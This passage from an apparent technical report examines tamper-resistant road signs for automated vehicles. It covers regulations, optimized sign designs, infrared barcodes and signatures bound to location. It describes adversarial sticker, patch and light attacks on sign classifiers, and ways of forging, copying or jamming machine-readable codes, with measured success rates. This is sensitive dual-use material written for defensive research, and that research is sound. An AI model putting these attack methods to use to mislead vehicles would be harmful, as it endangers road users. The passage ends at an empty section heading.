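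If the agency misses two progress reports in a row, it loses its permission to experiment. States can add their own steps. Caltrans' *Process for Requesting and Conducting Experimentations for New Traffic Control Devices* (2025) describes a state committee that reviews requests at its quarterly meetings and sends the agency to FHWA first if the device would weaken a Standard. In Florida, a state engineer submits the requests for all state roads, according to FDOT's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*.

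None of these requirements covers how a device performs when someone tampers with it. An applicant could make this the hypothesis, but testing it on the road would be difficult because putting adversarial stickers on a working stop sign would endanger the public. FHWA can require a laboratory or closed-course study before it considers an open-road trial, and that study is the natural place to test for tampering. The road trial could then show whether drivers understand the new sign and whether it lasts.

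The applicant, the developer and the supplier must also certify that the device is in the public domain, free of patents and trade secret claims. Other agencies must be free to use the design, so the rule fits badly with a machine-only code that is secure only while its pattern stays secret. A code with a published format and a secret digital key for issuing genuine signs would fit better. FHWA allows legal protection for components such as an internal circuit board, which suggests that the key could stay private.

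A successful experiment does not put a device into general use. FHWA may issue an interim approval, which lets other agencies use the device if they request permission in writing and keep a list of where they install it. Approval ordinarily requires published research showing a significant improvement in safety or operation, and scattered local trials are not enough. Without interim approval, the device has to wait for a new edition of the manual. If a city began a two-year trial in January 2027, its final report would be due by the end of March 2029. If FHWA then adopted the device in an edition at the end of 2031, states would have until about the start of 2034 to follow, seven years after the trial began.

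### The European rules

Most European countries follow the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a 1968 United Nations treaty to which the United States is not a party. Like the MUTCD, it ties a sign's class to its shape and color, but it gives governments more choice. For example, a stop sign can be either an octagon or a red-bordered circle containing an inverted triangle. Countries may also modify symbols if they keep the symbols' essential characteristics.

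The Convention addresses interference more directly than Part 5. Governments undertake to prohibit people from attaching anything to a sign that is unrelated to its purpose, and from putting up objects that road users might confuse with a sign. These prohibitions cover adversarial stickers and fake signs on billboards, whether or not a computer generated the pattern, but they do not make signs harder to alter. The Convention has no counterpart to the American invisibility rule. A code that repeats the sign's message is arguably related to its purpose, though a government would still have to keep the sign legible.

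The European Union's Directive 2008/96/EC on road infrastructure safety management, as amended by Directive (EU) 2019/1936, requires member states to pay specific attention to how well both human drivers and automated driver assistance systems can read and detect signs and markings. It also required a group of experts to assess by June 2021 whether common specifications were worthwhile. The experts had to consider how the technologies interact with the road, the effects of weather and traffic, and the frequency and cost of maintenance, but the directive did not list tampering as a factor.

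The amended directive allows but does not require the European Commission to adopt common specifications. Without them, a member state has to consider machine readability but need not reach any particular level of it. American authorities have detailed designs to follow but no duty to consider automated vehicles. Neither approach sets a measurable target for resisting tampering.

### Changes under way in 2026

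The first revision of the 11th edition did not change this position. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) describes the revision, in force from March 5, 2026, as technical corrections with no substantive effect. The only technical correction to Part 5 concerns dotted lane markings at entrance ramps, according to FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes*.

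A larger revision may follow, because Congress requires an update every four years. NACTO expected work on the next one to begin in late 2026, with a deadline of December 2027. Proposals often come from the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD), which can recommend changes to FHWA but cannot make them. NCUTCD's *Dotted Edge Line Consistency Between Parts 3 and 5* (2026) records that its council approved another change to the wording on dotted lines in January 2026. Its *Sponsor Comments to Technical Committees and Joint Task Forces Recommendations* (2026) listed, for the June meeting, a review of Part 5 against recommendations from a national highway research program. A presentation by Wisconsin's transportation department, *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, also mentions work with automated vehicle manufacturers on expanding Part 5.

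Money for infrastructure depends on a separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which would fund federal surface transportation programs for five years. A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May 2026. According to the *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026) from ITS America, a trade association for transportation technology, the bill would define "digital infrastructure" in law and make it eligible for several large highway programs. The definition includes communications systems, sensors, servers and software that secure or exchange data. It could plausibly cover roadside radios or a database of traffic rules, but an ordinary sign with a better coating would have to qualify another way.

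Two smaller provisions relate more directly to tampering. One would let an existing $60 million-a-year technology grant program pay for cybersecurity. The other would order the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to study physical and cybersecurity risks to intelligent transportation systems, the electronic equipment that manages traffic. Neither would specifically fund tamper-resistant signs.

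In July the committee's chair, Sam Graves, did not expect the full House to vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Congress then passed a stopgap extending the existing programs to December 11, 2026 (APTA, 2026, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*).

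## Redesigning the visible sign

Carmakers can make sign-recognition software harder to fool through adversarial training, in which the software learns from tampered images. The aim is to find the model parameters θ that give

min over θ of E[ max over δ in D of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image of a sign, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. D is the set of changes an attacker could make, such as any coloring of a few small stickers, and E is the average over many images. The inner "max" represents the attacker's search for the most damaging change. The outer "min" represents the carmaker's response, in which a computer searches for damaging changes to each batch of images and then adjusts θ so that the model reads the changed images correctly.

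This formula takes the signs as given. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, pointed out that the people who build a vision system sometimes control the objects it has to recognize, as when a drone operator can repaint the landing pad. They kept the model fixed and reversed the attacker's calculation, searching for the pattern that minimizes the loss. Digitally adding a pattern covering 5% of each image raised a standard classifier's accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 kinds of image corruption, none of which they had used to design the pattern.

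Salman and colleagues tested their patterns against noise and bad weather, but not against an attacker, who could peel a helpful sticker off a sign or put a harmful one next to it. In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang (2022) proposed putting helpful stickers on traffic signs, which would spare a road authority from replacing them. But Wang also warned that earlier patterns of this kind often did little for models other than the one they were computed for, and could even make those models perform worse. This is a serious problem for a road authority, which does not know what software passing cars use.

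### Optimizing the standard itself

Shua, David and Sharif combined the two ideas by optimizing the sign standard and the model together. In the notation above, their problem is

min over θ and s in S of E[ max over δ in D of L(f_θ(r(s, y, c) + δ), y) ]

where s is a sign standard, S is the set of standards that the designers are willing to accept, and r(s, y, c) is a realistic image of sign type y, drawn to standard s, in scene c. The set S is where human needs enter the calculation. Shua and colleagues let only the pictogram (the symbol on the sign) and its color change, and kept the red-bordered circles and triangles.

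They used seven European sign types: three bans (no overtaking, no overtaking by trucks, and no trucks) and four warnings (slippery road, road works, children crossing, and cyclists crossing). They pasted the pictograms into 14 street scenes, added mirror images, and made 225 distorted versions of each, which gave 22,050 images. The distortions, such as blur and darkness, had to be differentiable, meaning that the computer could calculate how a slight change in a pictogram's color would affect the loss on the final image.

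To choose the pictograms, Shua and colleagues found five alternatives for each sign type on the web, adversarially trained five models on each alternative, and kept the pictogram with the highest average accuracy under attack. They then adjusted the colors over 400 rounds, starting from random ones. In each round, they trained the model on attacked images for a quarter of a pass through the data, then moved every color a small step in the direction that lowered the loss. They ran the whole process ten times and reported the run that did best on separate validation images.

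To measure the result, Shua and colleagues used an attack that puts four square stickers on a sign, covering about 5% of the image in total. The attack tries different sticker positions, keeps the most damaging ones, and then computes the colors. It was stronger than the three published methods they compared it with. The table gives the share of images that two kinds of neural network read correctly after adversarial training.

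| Network | Sign design | No tampering | Four stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Original | 95.81% | 67.53% |
| ResNet | Optimized | 97.11% | 83.86% |
| MobileNet | Original | 92.50% | 45.28% |
| MobileNet | Optimized | 95.58% | 69.86% |

The new design halved ResNet's errors under attack, from about 32% of images to 16%. The gain does not depend on the model that Shua and colleagues developed along with the signs. When they trained new models from scratch on the finished design, accuracy under sticker attack was within 1.66 percentage points of the original model's. An authority could therefore publish a design and leave the training to carmakers.

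Most of the improvement came from color. The optimized colors were close to black, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan, which are extremes of what a screen can show. Which sign gets which color also seems to matter, because assigning these seven colors at random did worse than changing the pictograms alone. There were seven sign types, so each could have its own extreme color. The German benchmark has 43, and a full standard would have to reuse colors or use closer shades, which would probably reduce the gain.

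Relying on color also causes problems for some drivers. Color vision deficiency affects one man in 12, according to *Applications of Color in Design for Color-Deficient Users* (2017). A driver who confuses red and green could still recognize a pictogram by its outline, but only if it stands out against the background. Shua and colleagues leave color blindness to future work.

The researchers ran an online study to check whether people in general could read the new signs. Each participant saw 14 images in one of three designs and chose among seven labels for each. Of the 118 people who finished, the researchers excluded ten with unusually low scores, leaving 108. Average accuracy was 94% for the existing signs and 93% for the signs optimized against stickers, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 90% for a third design, optimized against faint changes to every pixel,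 a statistically significant drop.

These results are encouraging, but the study was far from a driving test. Participants first saw a legend explaining the signs, and they could take their time over still images. A driver who sees a magenta truck on a sign for the first time at 50 mph has neither advantage. The study also excluded the lowest scorers, who may have been the people who found the new signs hardest. Shua and colleagues say the method is not ready for use on roads.

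### A background that identifies the sign

Some defenses against stickers hide parts of the image. In one version, the software makes many copies of the picture, blacks out all but a small area of each, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. A sticker can affect only the copies in which some of it is visible. If the correct label leads the runner-up by M votes on a clean sign and the sticker is visible in k copies, then at worst k votes move from the correct label to the runner-up. This cuts the lead by 2k, so the sticker can't change the answer if M is greater than 2k. With 100 copies and a sticker visible in 20 of them, a lead of 41 votes is enough.

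A small piece of one of today's signs may not show which sign it is. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found the same problem with PatchCleanser, a defense that hides a small area and keeps the rest. It uses 36 overlapping masks, so wherever the sticker is, at least one mask covers it completely. With that mask, the model gets the same input as it would from a clean sign. If the answers differ between masks, the software checks them by adding a second mask. A wrong answer fails this check because adding the mask that covers the sticker restores the correct answer.

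The guarantee holds for an image if the model reads the untampered version correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. With ordinary training, only 1.7% to 4.8% of the German benchmark images met this condition, even though the stickers covered only 2.4% of each image. None of the 651 speed limit images did, because a 30, a 50 and an 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits.

*RED* (Robust Environmental Design; Yang, 2024) redesigns signs so that a classifier can recognize each one from any small visible area. It replaces the plain background with a grid of colored squares, different for each sign type, and keeps the words and shape. A computer adjusts the colors and the classifier together, training only on clean images. The car then takes the majority vote described above.

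The classifier needed to see much less of a sign when the sign had a grid. With 20% of the image visible, it recognized 65% of ordinary US signs and 99% of signs with a three-by-three grid. The same grid raised accuracy on German signs from 71% to 98%. Finer grids were no better, and with 13% of the image visible, a ten-by-ten grid did worse than a three-by-three one.

The next table shows Yang's results on the US signs. The sticker attack is the 2018 method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the patches cover 10% or 30% of the image.

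| Design and method | No tampering | Stickers | 10% patch | 30% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign, whole image | 99% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ordinary sign, majority vote | 82% | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| Grid sign, majority vote | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% |

On German signs, the redesign scored at least 98% in every column. The comparison with ordinary signs is less certain there, because Yang reports the majority vote's accuracy on clean images as 84% in one table and 96% in another.

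Yang also printed eight of the redesigned signs on paper boards, 16 by 18 inches, and took about 50 photographs of each in different places, weather and light. Accuracy under attack on these photographs was between 93% and 99%, about the same as in the digital tests. This shows that the colors survive printing and daylight on new boards, but not how they look after years of sun. Yang describes printing the signs but not the patches, and may have added the patches to the photographs by computer.

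The more basic worry is that RED relies on a feature of the sign that people ignore. If the software depends on the colored squares, an attacker could copy the grid of a speed limit sign onto the background of a stop sign and leave the word "STOP" alone. Drivers would stop, but the software's vote might go to the speed limit. Yang tested patches of different shapes, including several small ones designed to defeat the vote, but covered no more than 30% of the image and did not test a copied grid. The design might also make false signs easier to produce, since a few colored squares on a billboard would be enough to suggest a sign, though the car's detector might not treat the billboard as one.

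### From cropped pictures to a street

Both redesigns concern classification, and the tests always gave the classifier a picture with a sign in it. On a road, the software has to detect the sign first. A hiding attack targets detection, and a classifier that resists stickers does not help if the detector misses the sign. New pictograms probably make little difference to detection, because detectors are likely to rely on a sign's outline and general appearance. A colored grid changes that appearance and could help or hurt detection, but Yang did not test this effect.

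The choice of signs also limits how far the results apply to cars on sale. The four cars that Wang and colleagues tested recognize stop signs, speed limits or both, but Shua and colleagues' seven sign types include neither, unlike Yang's. Accuracy on single images can also differ from accuracy over a car's whole approach to a sign, particularly in cars that store a sign after reading it once.

Shua and colleagues added all their stickers digitally. They argue that this makes their accuracy figures conservative, because printing and photographing a sticker would weaken it. *REAP* (Hingun, 2023) partly supports this. The benchmark places patches on more than 14,000 signs in street photographs, with realistic angles and lighting, and its experiments suggest that patches may be less of a threat than researchers had believed. But they also suggest that a patch's success in simpler digital tests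 does not predict its success in practice. If real stickers rarely fool software reading today's signs, a redesign would improve accuracy by less than the 16 points in the digital test.

Attackers will also adapt to any new design. Shua and colleagues' evidence on this is better than Yang's because their attack searches for the sticker positions and colors that most mislead the model being tested. The evidence still comes from particular attacks and is not a guarantee. Shua and colleagues also used a verification tool to try to prove that no faint pixel change could fool their ResNet model. The tool found no successful attack, but within ten minutes it could not prove any image safe.

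Redesigning the sign does not prevent other kinds of tampering. People can still steal it or turn it around, and forgers can copy the new design as easily as the old one because a standard has to be public. The street-art pictures of Ma and colleagues do not require a genuine sign.

Attacks that use light are also hard to stop by redesigning the sign. The majority vote works because a sticker covers only part of the sign, but light can fall across the whole face and reach every copy. Karame (2026) describes using an ordinary infrared flashlight to project a pattern from a transparent film onto traffic signs, which can make software report a particular wrong sign. *The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, 2025) reports an attack in which invisible ultraviolet light makes material on a sign glow. It succeeded 98.31% of the time in low light and 96.72% against five popular defenses. Neither attack was tested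 on a grid or a new color, so these redesigns might resist such light better than a plain sign, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

### Old signs, new signs and software that knows only one

Even an effective redesign may not be allowed on the road. US rules forbid RED's colored backgrounds and the new pictogram colors outside a federally approved experiment. European countries have more freedom to modify symbols, so new pictograms in the existing colors would be the easiest change to make there. However, the pictograms contributed less than the colors to the gain Shua and colleagues reported.

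Existing software would then have to read signs it had never seen. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) measured how well it might do so by comparing Austria's current pictograms, Germany's, and a proposed Austrian set designed to be easier for people to read. The researchers placed 24 types of prohibitory and warning sign in photographs of Austrian highways, then degraded the images with noise, blur, rain and lower resolution. The three sets of images were identical except for the pictograms. Shua and colleagues later adapted this method to make their own images.

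Models that Maletzky and colleagues trained on the current Austrian signs correctly classified 98.89% of them, but only 83.94% of the German signs and 80.18% of the proposed Austrian ones, although people who know one set would have little trouble with the others. A few sign types accounted for much of the drop in accuracy. For example, models trained on German signs correctly classified 82.03% of current Austrian signs overall, but only 1.13% of the signs that ban trucks with trailers, which they often misclassified as a ban on all trucks.

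Maletzky and colleagues suggest that the models learn small details that separate one sign from another, and that these details may disappear when a sign is redrawn. In the current Austrian warning sign for a cyclist crossing, the painted crossing is so thin that the models did not use it and relied on the person instead. The proposed sign has a bolder crossing to help people, but models trained on the old signs recognized it only 28.93% of the time. Models trained on the new set did as well as models trained on the old one.

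Each of these models was trained on only one country's signs, and real products usually train on many, so the true loss may be smaller. The images were also deliberately difficult. Still, the figures allow a rough comparison. In Shua and colleagues' tests, a ResNet model trained on the new signs read untampered signs 1.3 points better than one trained on the old signs. In the Austrian tests, a model that was not trained on the new signs did 18.7 points worse. If both figures held on real roads, cars would on average read untampered signs worse after a redesign unless about 94% of them had updated software. Attacks would have to be very common for the extra protection to make up for that loss.

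Carmakers could reduce this loss by training their software on the new signs before the first one goes up. Maletzky and colleagues' method needs only the pictogram drawings, so an authority could publish these in advance, and manufacturers could generate training images from them and update their cars. This would not help cars that no longer receive updates.

The old signs would also remain for a long time. If a design took seven years to get from trial to general adoption, and an authority then replaced one-fifteenth of its signs each year, half of the old signs would still be standing more than 14 years after the trial began, and the last would come down after 22. In the meantime, anyone planning to tamper with a sign could choose an old one that lacked the new protection.

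Better training can provide some of the benefit without new signs. Saxena and colleagues trained their model on images partly covered by the defense's own masks, especially over the center, so that it learned to use whatever stayed visible. The share of images with a guaranteed correct answer rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, although only for small digital patches. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with printed patches on a Speed Limit 35 sign, in which better training raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 of 16 (four models at four distances of up to 4.6 meters). The patches were not designed to beat the improved models, so an attacker who targeted those models might do better. But a carmaker can deliver a retrained model in its next software update, use it with every sign already in place, and withdraw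 it if it fails. For now, that makes better training a more sensible choice than a new visible design, which can be tested on a closed course in the meantime.

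## Codes on signs that only machines can read

A road sign can carry a second copy of its message in a form that drivers do not see. People and existing software go on reading the same face, which avoids one difficulty with redesigned signs. In the United States, the hidden copy also fits the MUTCD's rule that codes for vehicles must be invisible. The best-documented example is Smart Code, an infrared barcode from 3M, an American maker of reflective sheeting for road signs.

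### A barcode in infrared

Smart Code is a grid of cells, like a QR code, that 3M makes from clear film and laminates over a sign's ordinary sheeting. Five 3M employees describe the film in *"Invisible" 2D Bar Code to Enable Machine Readability of Road Signs* (Snyder, Dunn and colleagues, 2018). The film lets through about 92% of visible light but only about 1.5% of infrared light beyond roughly 900 nanometers. To read the code, a car needs an infrared lamp beside a camera that detects only wavelengths near 940 nanometers. The sheeting reflects the lamp's light back to the camera except where the film blocks it, so the covered cells look black and the others look light.

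At night, headlight beams cross the film twice, so a covered cell should return about 85% as much visible light as a bare one. 3M reports that after up to two months on the road, drivers could see the signs as well as before, and that 1,500 hours of artificial weathering did not reduce the reflected light. Signs usually stay up for many years, so neither test covers a normal service life.

One layout has 11 by 11 cells and holds twelve bytes. Six bytes carry data, which allows 281 trillion different codes, and the other six correct errors. The remaining cells help the camera find the grid. Another layout puts the sign's class, one of 256, in large cells that a camera can read from far away, and five bytes of data in smaller cells for closer range. 3M suggests that a code could carry the sign's message, its coordinates, its installation date, or a unique number that a vehicle looks up in a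 database. The first layout's six data bytes cannot hold all of these, since coordinates precise to a centimeter take about eight bytes.

A 3M manager told ITS International, a trade magazine, that the vehicle can then check the sign's face, read by its ordinary camera, against the code, read by its infrared camera. If stickers make the software report a speed limit but the code is for a stop sign, the mismatch shows that something is wrong. If stickers hide the sign from the software, the code may still reveal it. A false stop sign on a billboard would have no code, but a missing code is suspicious only where every real sign has one.

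### The Michigan and Texas trials

In 2017, 3M and Michigan's transportation department put coded signs in a construction zone on Interstate 75 outside Detroit. 3M's employees drove past 15 signs at 35 to 90 km/h and recorded how far away the camera could read the codes, which were 0.56 meters square. 3M, the vendor, reported that the camera read the first version from an average of 36 meters by day and 37 by night. After 3M improved the software and materials, the averages rose to 95 meters by day (48 readings) and 86 by night (46 readings).

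*3M™ Connected Roads* (Batchelor, 2018), a set of slides by a 3M manager, gives a longer reading distance for the same road, 150 meters at 60 mph. A car at that speed covers 26.8 meters per second, so it would reach the sign in 5.6 seconds. Stopping at a gentle 3 meters per second squared takes 120 meters, which leaves about one second to read the code and decide what to do. At 95 meters the car has 3.5 seconds and would have to brake immediately at 3.8 meters per second squared to stop in time.

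The 150-meter figure is doubtful, and the 95- and 86-meter figures are a better guide. Snyder and colleagues treat 150 meters as a goal for highway driving, and their fastest run was about 56 mph. Their camera had 2,448 pixels across a 29.6-degree field of view, so each 51-millimeter cell covered about 2.5 pixels at 95 meters. A camera needs at least two pixels per cell, and this one would have had fewer than that beyond 118 meters. Batchelor may have been describing a larger code or a different sensor, since the slides mention one in a test car from the parts supplier Magna.

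In Texas, also in 2017, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute demonstrated that equipment on a car could read invisible codes in traffic signs. Paul Carlson, an engineer there, suggested possible uses. For example, a car could recognize from a coded sign that it was going the wrong way, and brake or call for help. The codes could also help a road authority track each sign's condition. The institute's announcement gives no reading distance or speed, and Traffic Technology Today adds only that the reader was on one of the institute's own vehicles. Neither state's trial appears to have included tampering, so the trials show that a car can read such codes on a real road, but not that the codes resist an attacker.

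Smart Code does not seem to have become a regular product. According to Batchelor's slides, Michigan asked for a long-term installation. In January 2019, *Infrastructure for Assisted and Automated Vehicles* (Veoni, 2019) still listed the codes under future 3M signs, and in March 2020 the presentation *3M™ Connected Roads* (Holderness, 2020) included machine-readable signs. By August 2026 the 3M web page for this line of business featured two pavement-marking products and no coded sign. 3M does not appear to have announced a launch or a withdrawal. Almost no signs had codes and no customer's car could read them, which gave carmakers little reason to add infrared readers and road authorities little reason to buy coded signs.

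### Error correction and authentication

The six extra blocks in 3M's code protect against dirt, leaves and damage. They use Reed-Solomon coding, the method that lets a phone read a scratched QR code. If a code has n blocks and k of them carry data, any two valid codes differ in at least d = n − k + 1 blocks, and the decoder can repair up to (d − 1)/2 wrong blocks. 3M's code has n = 12 and k = 6, so d is 7 and the decoder can repair three wrong blocks.

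Error correction does not show who made a code, because the method is public and anyone can compute the extra blocks for any message. It can also help a forger. The long-range part of 3M's other layout has five blocks, one of them data, so the codes for any two sign classes differ in all five. If someone changes three blocks to match a different class, the decoder treats the two genuine blocks as errors, corrects them, and reads the sign as the forged class.

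Authenticating a code requires a digital signature. The road authority computes the signature from the code's data with a secret private key, and vehicles check it with the matching public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature for new data without the private key, and changing one bit of the data makes the check fail. Encryption, by contrast, hides a code's content but does not stop anyone from copying the whole code.

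Batchelor lists "encryptable" and "authenticatable" as goals for coded signs. 3M's *Transportation trends*, an undated page from its Canadian branch, predicts that unspecified "digital security methods" will prevent spoofing. The Michigan layout had only six bytes for data, too few for any standard digital signature.

### What a signature bound to a location stops

A signature proves that the authority issued a code, but not that the code belongs on the post where it appears. Someone could photograph the code on a genuine 65 mph sign with an infrared camera and reproduce it beside a school, and its signature would still be valid. The authority can prevent this by including the sign's location in the signed data. Sixteen bytes would be enough, for example two for the class of sign, four each for latitude and longitude, one for the direction of travel, two each for the dates of issue and expiry,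 and one to identify the authority's key. The vehicle rejects the code if the signed position or direction does not match its own.

The table shows which attacks would succeed against each type of code.

| Attack on the code | Error correction only | Signed message | Signed message, location and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a new code for a different rule | Succeeds | Vehicle rejects it | Vehicle rejects it |
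| Copying a valid code to another place | Succeeds | Succeeds | Vehicle rejects it, unless the places are very close |
| Moving the whole sign, or turning it to face another street | Succeeds | Succeeds | Vehicle rejects it |
| Putting an outdated sign back where it used to stand | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds until the code expires |
| Covering the code | Succeeds if the cover is large enough | The same | The same |
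| Replacing the sign with one that has no code | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Jamming the infrared camera | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The location check depends on how accurately the vehicle knows its own position. If its estimate can be off by ten meters, a code from a 30 mph service road could pass the check on the highway beside it, since both roads run in the same direction. The vehicle also has to get its position from a source other than the code. 3M promotes its codes as a way for vehicles to find their location when satellite signals are poor, but if a car takes its position from a copied code, the check will always pass.

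A printed code cannot be updated, so if a town lowers a limit from 45 to 30 mph, the old sign's code remains genuine for that spot. A short expiry date would limit how long vehicles accept the old code, but the authority would have to replace codes more often than signs wear out.

A signature also cannot help when the vehicle receives no code. If someone covers the code with infrared-blocking film or swaps the sign for a plain one, the result looks like an older sign that never had a code. The vehicle can detect the loss only if it has a list of the signs that should have one. A bright infrared lamp aimed at the approaching car could also blind the code reader. The reader has to be sensitive to infrared, and laser attacks on unfiltered cameras exploit that same sensitivity. A carmaker would therefore do better to read the code with a separate camera that has a narrow filter, as 3M did, than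 to remove the infrared filter from the camera that reads the sign's face.

Digitally signing the codes therefore stops most attempts to give a vehicle a false code, but attackers can still block or remove the real one. Signing still helps, because a car that does not rely on the code is no worse off without it than today's cars are.

### Fitting a signature on the sign

The signature has to be readable from far enough away, and larger codes have smaller cells. *Secure Location-Aware Authentication and Communication for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Shoghi Ghalehshahii, Hadidi and colleagues, 2020) works out the sizes for a related purpose, QR codes on vehicles that display the key for checking their radio messages. In slightly simplified notation, the width of a code is

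width = 2·tan(θ/2)·l·M·P / N

where θ is the camera's field of view, l is the distance, M is the number of cells across the code, P is the number of pixels needed per cell, and N is the number of pixels across the image. The distance at which a given camera can read a code is therefore proportional to the width of a cell.

Shoghi Ghalehshahii and colleagues chose the Ed25519 signature method because it is compact, with a 64-byte signature and a 32-byte public key. The vehicle can already hold the key, so the sign has to carry only the signature and the data. The vehicle also needs certificates to show whose key it is. With 16 bytes of data, the sign carries 80 bytes, or 640 bits, which fit in a 26-by-26 grid of cells. A quantum computer could eventually forge Ed25519 signatures, possibly while the sign is still standing. ML-DSA-44, a standard signature method designed to resist quantum computers,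 has a 2,420-byte signature, which with the same data needs a grid of about 140 by 140 cells.

The next table assumes that the code fills a 30-inch (762 mm) square sign and that the camera matches the average daytime performance of 3M's camera in Michigan. The rows with error correction double the number of bits, as 3M's layout does. The signed codes don't include the extra cells that help a camera find the grid, so the true distances would be slightly shorter.

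| Contents | Grid | Cell width | Reading distance | Time at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-byte identifier in 3M's layout | 11 × 11 | 69 mm | 129 m | 4.8 s |
| Data and Ed25519 signature | 26 × 26 | 29 mm | 55 m | 2.0 s |
| The same, with error correction | 36 × 36 | 21 mm | 40 m | 1.5 s |
| Data and ML-DSA-44 signature | 140 × 140 | 5 mm | 10 m | 0.4 s |
| The same, with error correction | 198 × 198 | 4 mm | 7 m | 0.3 s |

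The compact signature would suit town streets, where a car at 30 mph needs 30 meters to stop gently, but not highways. Even in town the margin is small. The largest upright square that fits on a 30-inch octagonal stop sign is about 539 mm wide, so the error-corrected code would be readable from only 28 meters.

The post-quantum signature is impractical at any ordinary speed. Reading it from 55 meters would take about 13,000 pixels across the same field of view, more than five times as many as 3M's camera had. A two-part layout like 3M's could help with the compact signature. The car would read the sign's class from large cells while still far away, begin to slow, and check the signature when it got closer.

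An authority could instead put only an identifier on the sign and keep everything else in a register, an official database that it digitally signs as a whole. Veoni describes a version in which each sign has a unique number and the vehicle stores the accompanying data or requests it. A copied identifier fails in a new location because the register lists where it belongs, and the authority can withdraw an outdated sign by changing its entry. The signature also no longer has to fit on the sign.

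A vehicle without a current copy of the register learns nothing from an identifier. If it has a copy, it already knows which rule applies there, so the code adds less. The code can still confirm that the sign is standing and help the vehicle locate itself. For permanent signs, the identifier seems the better choice, because vehicles can read it from more than twice as far as a signed code and the authority can later change the signature method without touching the signs. A signed code makes more sense where vehicles have no register or radio coverage.

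### Looking for signs of interference

A vehicle can look for evidence that someone has altered a code even if the code has no signature. Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, propose counting the symbols, or blocks, that the decoder had to correct. Blur and bad weather normally cause some errors, but a large number could mean interference. If the threshold for suspicion were fixed, however, attackers would know how many errors they could cause without being detected.

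They treat the problem as a game in which the detector moves first. It picks a probability of raising an alert for each possible number of corrected symbols. The attacker knows these probabilities and chooses the most damaging change. In simplified form, the detector looks for the alert probabilities π that give

min over π of max over attacks of [ γ₁·P(no alert) + γ₂·P(wrong or failed reading) + γ₃·P(false alarm) − γ₄·(symbols changed) ]

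where each γ is a weight for how much that outcome matters. The last term makes attacks that need more work count for less. After some simplification, an ordinary computer can solve the problem for codes with about a million distinct signs.

In one calculated example, the code has 15 symbols, three of which carry the message, and each symbol has a 10% chance of being misread. The detector reduced the worst-case loss from 7,718 to 107, with false alarms on 0.18% of readings. The loss is in arbitrary units that depend on the chosen weights, and Sayin and colleagues did not test real signs. Interstate 75 carries about 170,000 vehicles a day near Detroit, according to ITS International. If all of them had readers, each sign there would produce about 300 false alerts a day at that error rate. An authority would therefore have to look for signs with far more alerts than their neighbors.

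The game's solution shows a more important weakness. The detector is more likely to raise an alert when a code has many errors, so the attacker's best response is to rewrite the code almost completely to closely match a different valid one. A perfect forgery has no more errors than a genuine code, so only a signature, or a comparison with the sign's face, a register or another source, would catch it. The detector is better suited to finding clumsy or partial tampering and ordinary wear.

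### Radar, lidar and magnetic codes

Radar works in fog, and many cars already have it. Nolan, Qian and Zhang (2021), in *RoS*, built a tag from printed circuit boards that needs no power. Its rows of small antennas reflect a radar beam back toward the car, and the spacing between the rows encodes four bits, enough for 16 messages. They tested the tag from a car moving at 10 to 30 mph and, separately, in artificial fog. The radar could read it from up to six meters away. They estimated an error rate below 0.6% per bit from the signal strength, which means up to a 2.4% chance of at least one error in a four-bit message.

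The radar has to scan the tag from a range of angles, so the car reads the code while passing it. An authority would therefore have to put the tag well ahead of the sign. Nolan and colleagues calculate that a commercial radar, which is more powerful than their development board, could read a tag from up to 52 meters away, but they did not test one.

*R-fiducial* (Bansal, Dunna and colleagues, 2022) reports a range of 25 meters with every tag detected. To stop within that distance from 30 mph, a car would have to brake at 3.6 meters per second squared, somewhat harder than a gentle stop. The tag switches its reflection on and off in a distinctive pattern and needs a coin battery, which lasts more than a year and would then have to be replaced. The tests used a 24 GHz radar, whereas current automotive radars work at 76 to 81 GHz, and Nolan and colleagues argue that switching tags are hard to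 adapt to those frequencies. *A Metalens-based Bicycle Safety Reflector for Autonomous Vehicle Radars* (2026) reports that an automotive radar detected a tag from 71 meters, but the radar was on a tripod and the test did not include reading a code.

Lidar can tell dark squares from light ones by how strongly they reflect its laser. *LiDARTag* (2019) uses this difference to read a 16-bit printed marker, and *Mapping and Localization Using LiDAR Fiducial Markers* (2025) calls LiDARTag the first marker system of its kind for lidar. People can see the marker's black and white squares, so US rules would not allow it on a sign that faces drivers.

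Ordinary signs already give lidar some useful information, because the face reflects strongly and the back is dull. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used this difference to raise the precision of "back of sign" labels from 0.81 to 0.83. The same measurement might expose a false sign on plain paper or a screen. The paper did not test this, and an attacker could print on reflective sheeting instead.

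Sakulneya and Roesler (2024), in *Smart Construction Work-Zone Safety with V2I Passive Material Sensing*, put a magnetic code on the road surface. They mixed a magnetic powder into a pavement coating, laid eight strips of it in a parking lot, and pushed a cart with magnetic sensors over them. The signals gave the cart's speed and lane position and could indicate a lane merge. A roadside lamp cannot jam such a code, but a vehicle can read it only while over a strip, and the researchers have not yet tested it with a car.

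### A code that nobody can see

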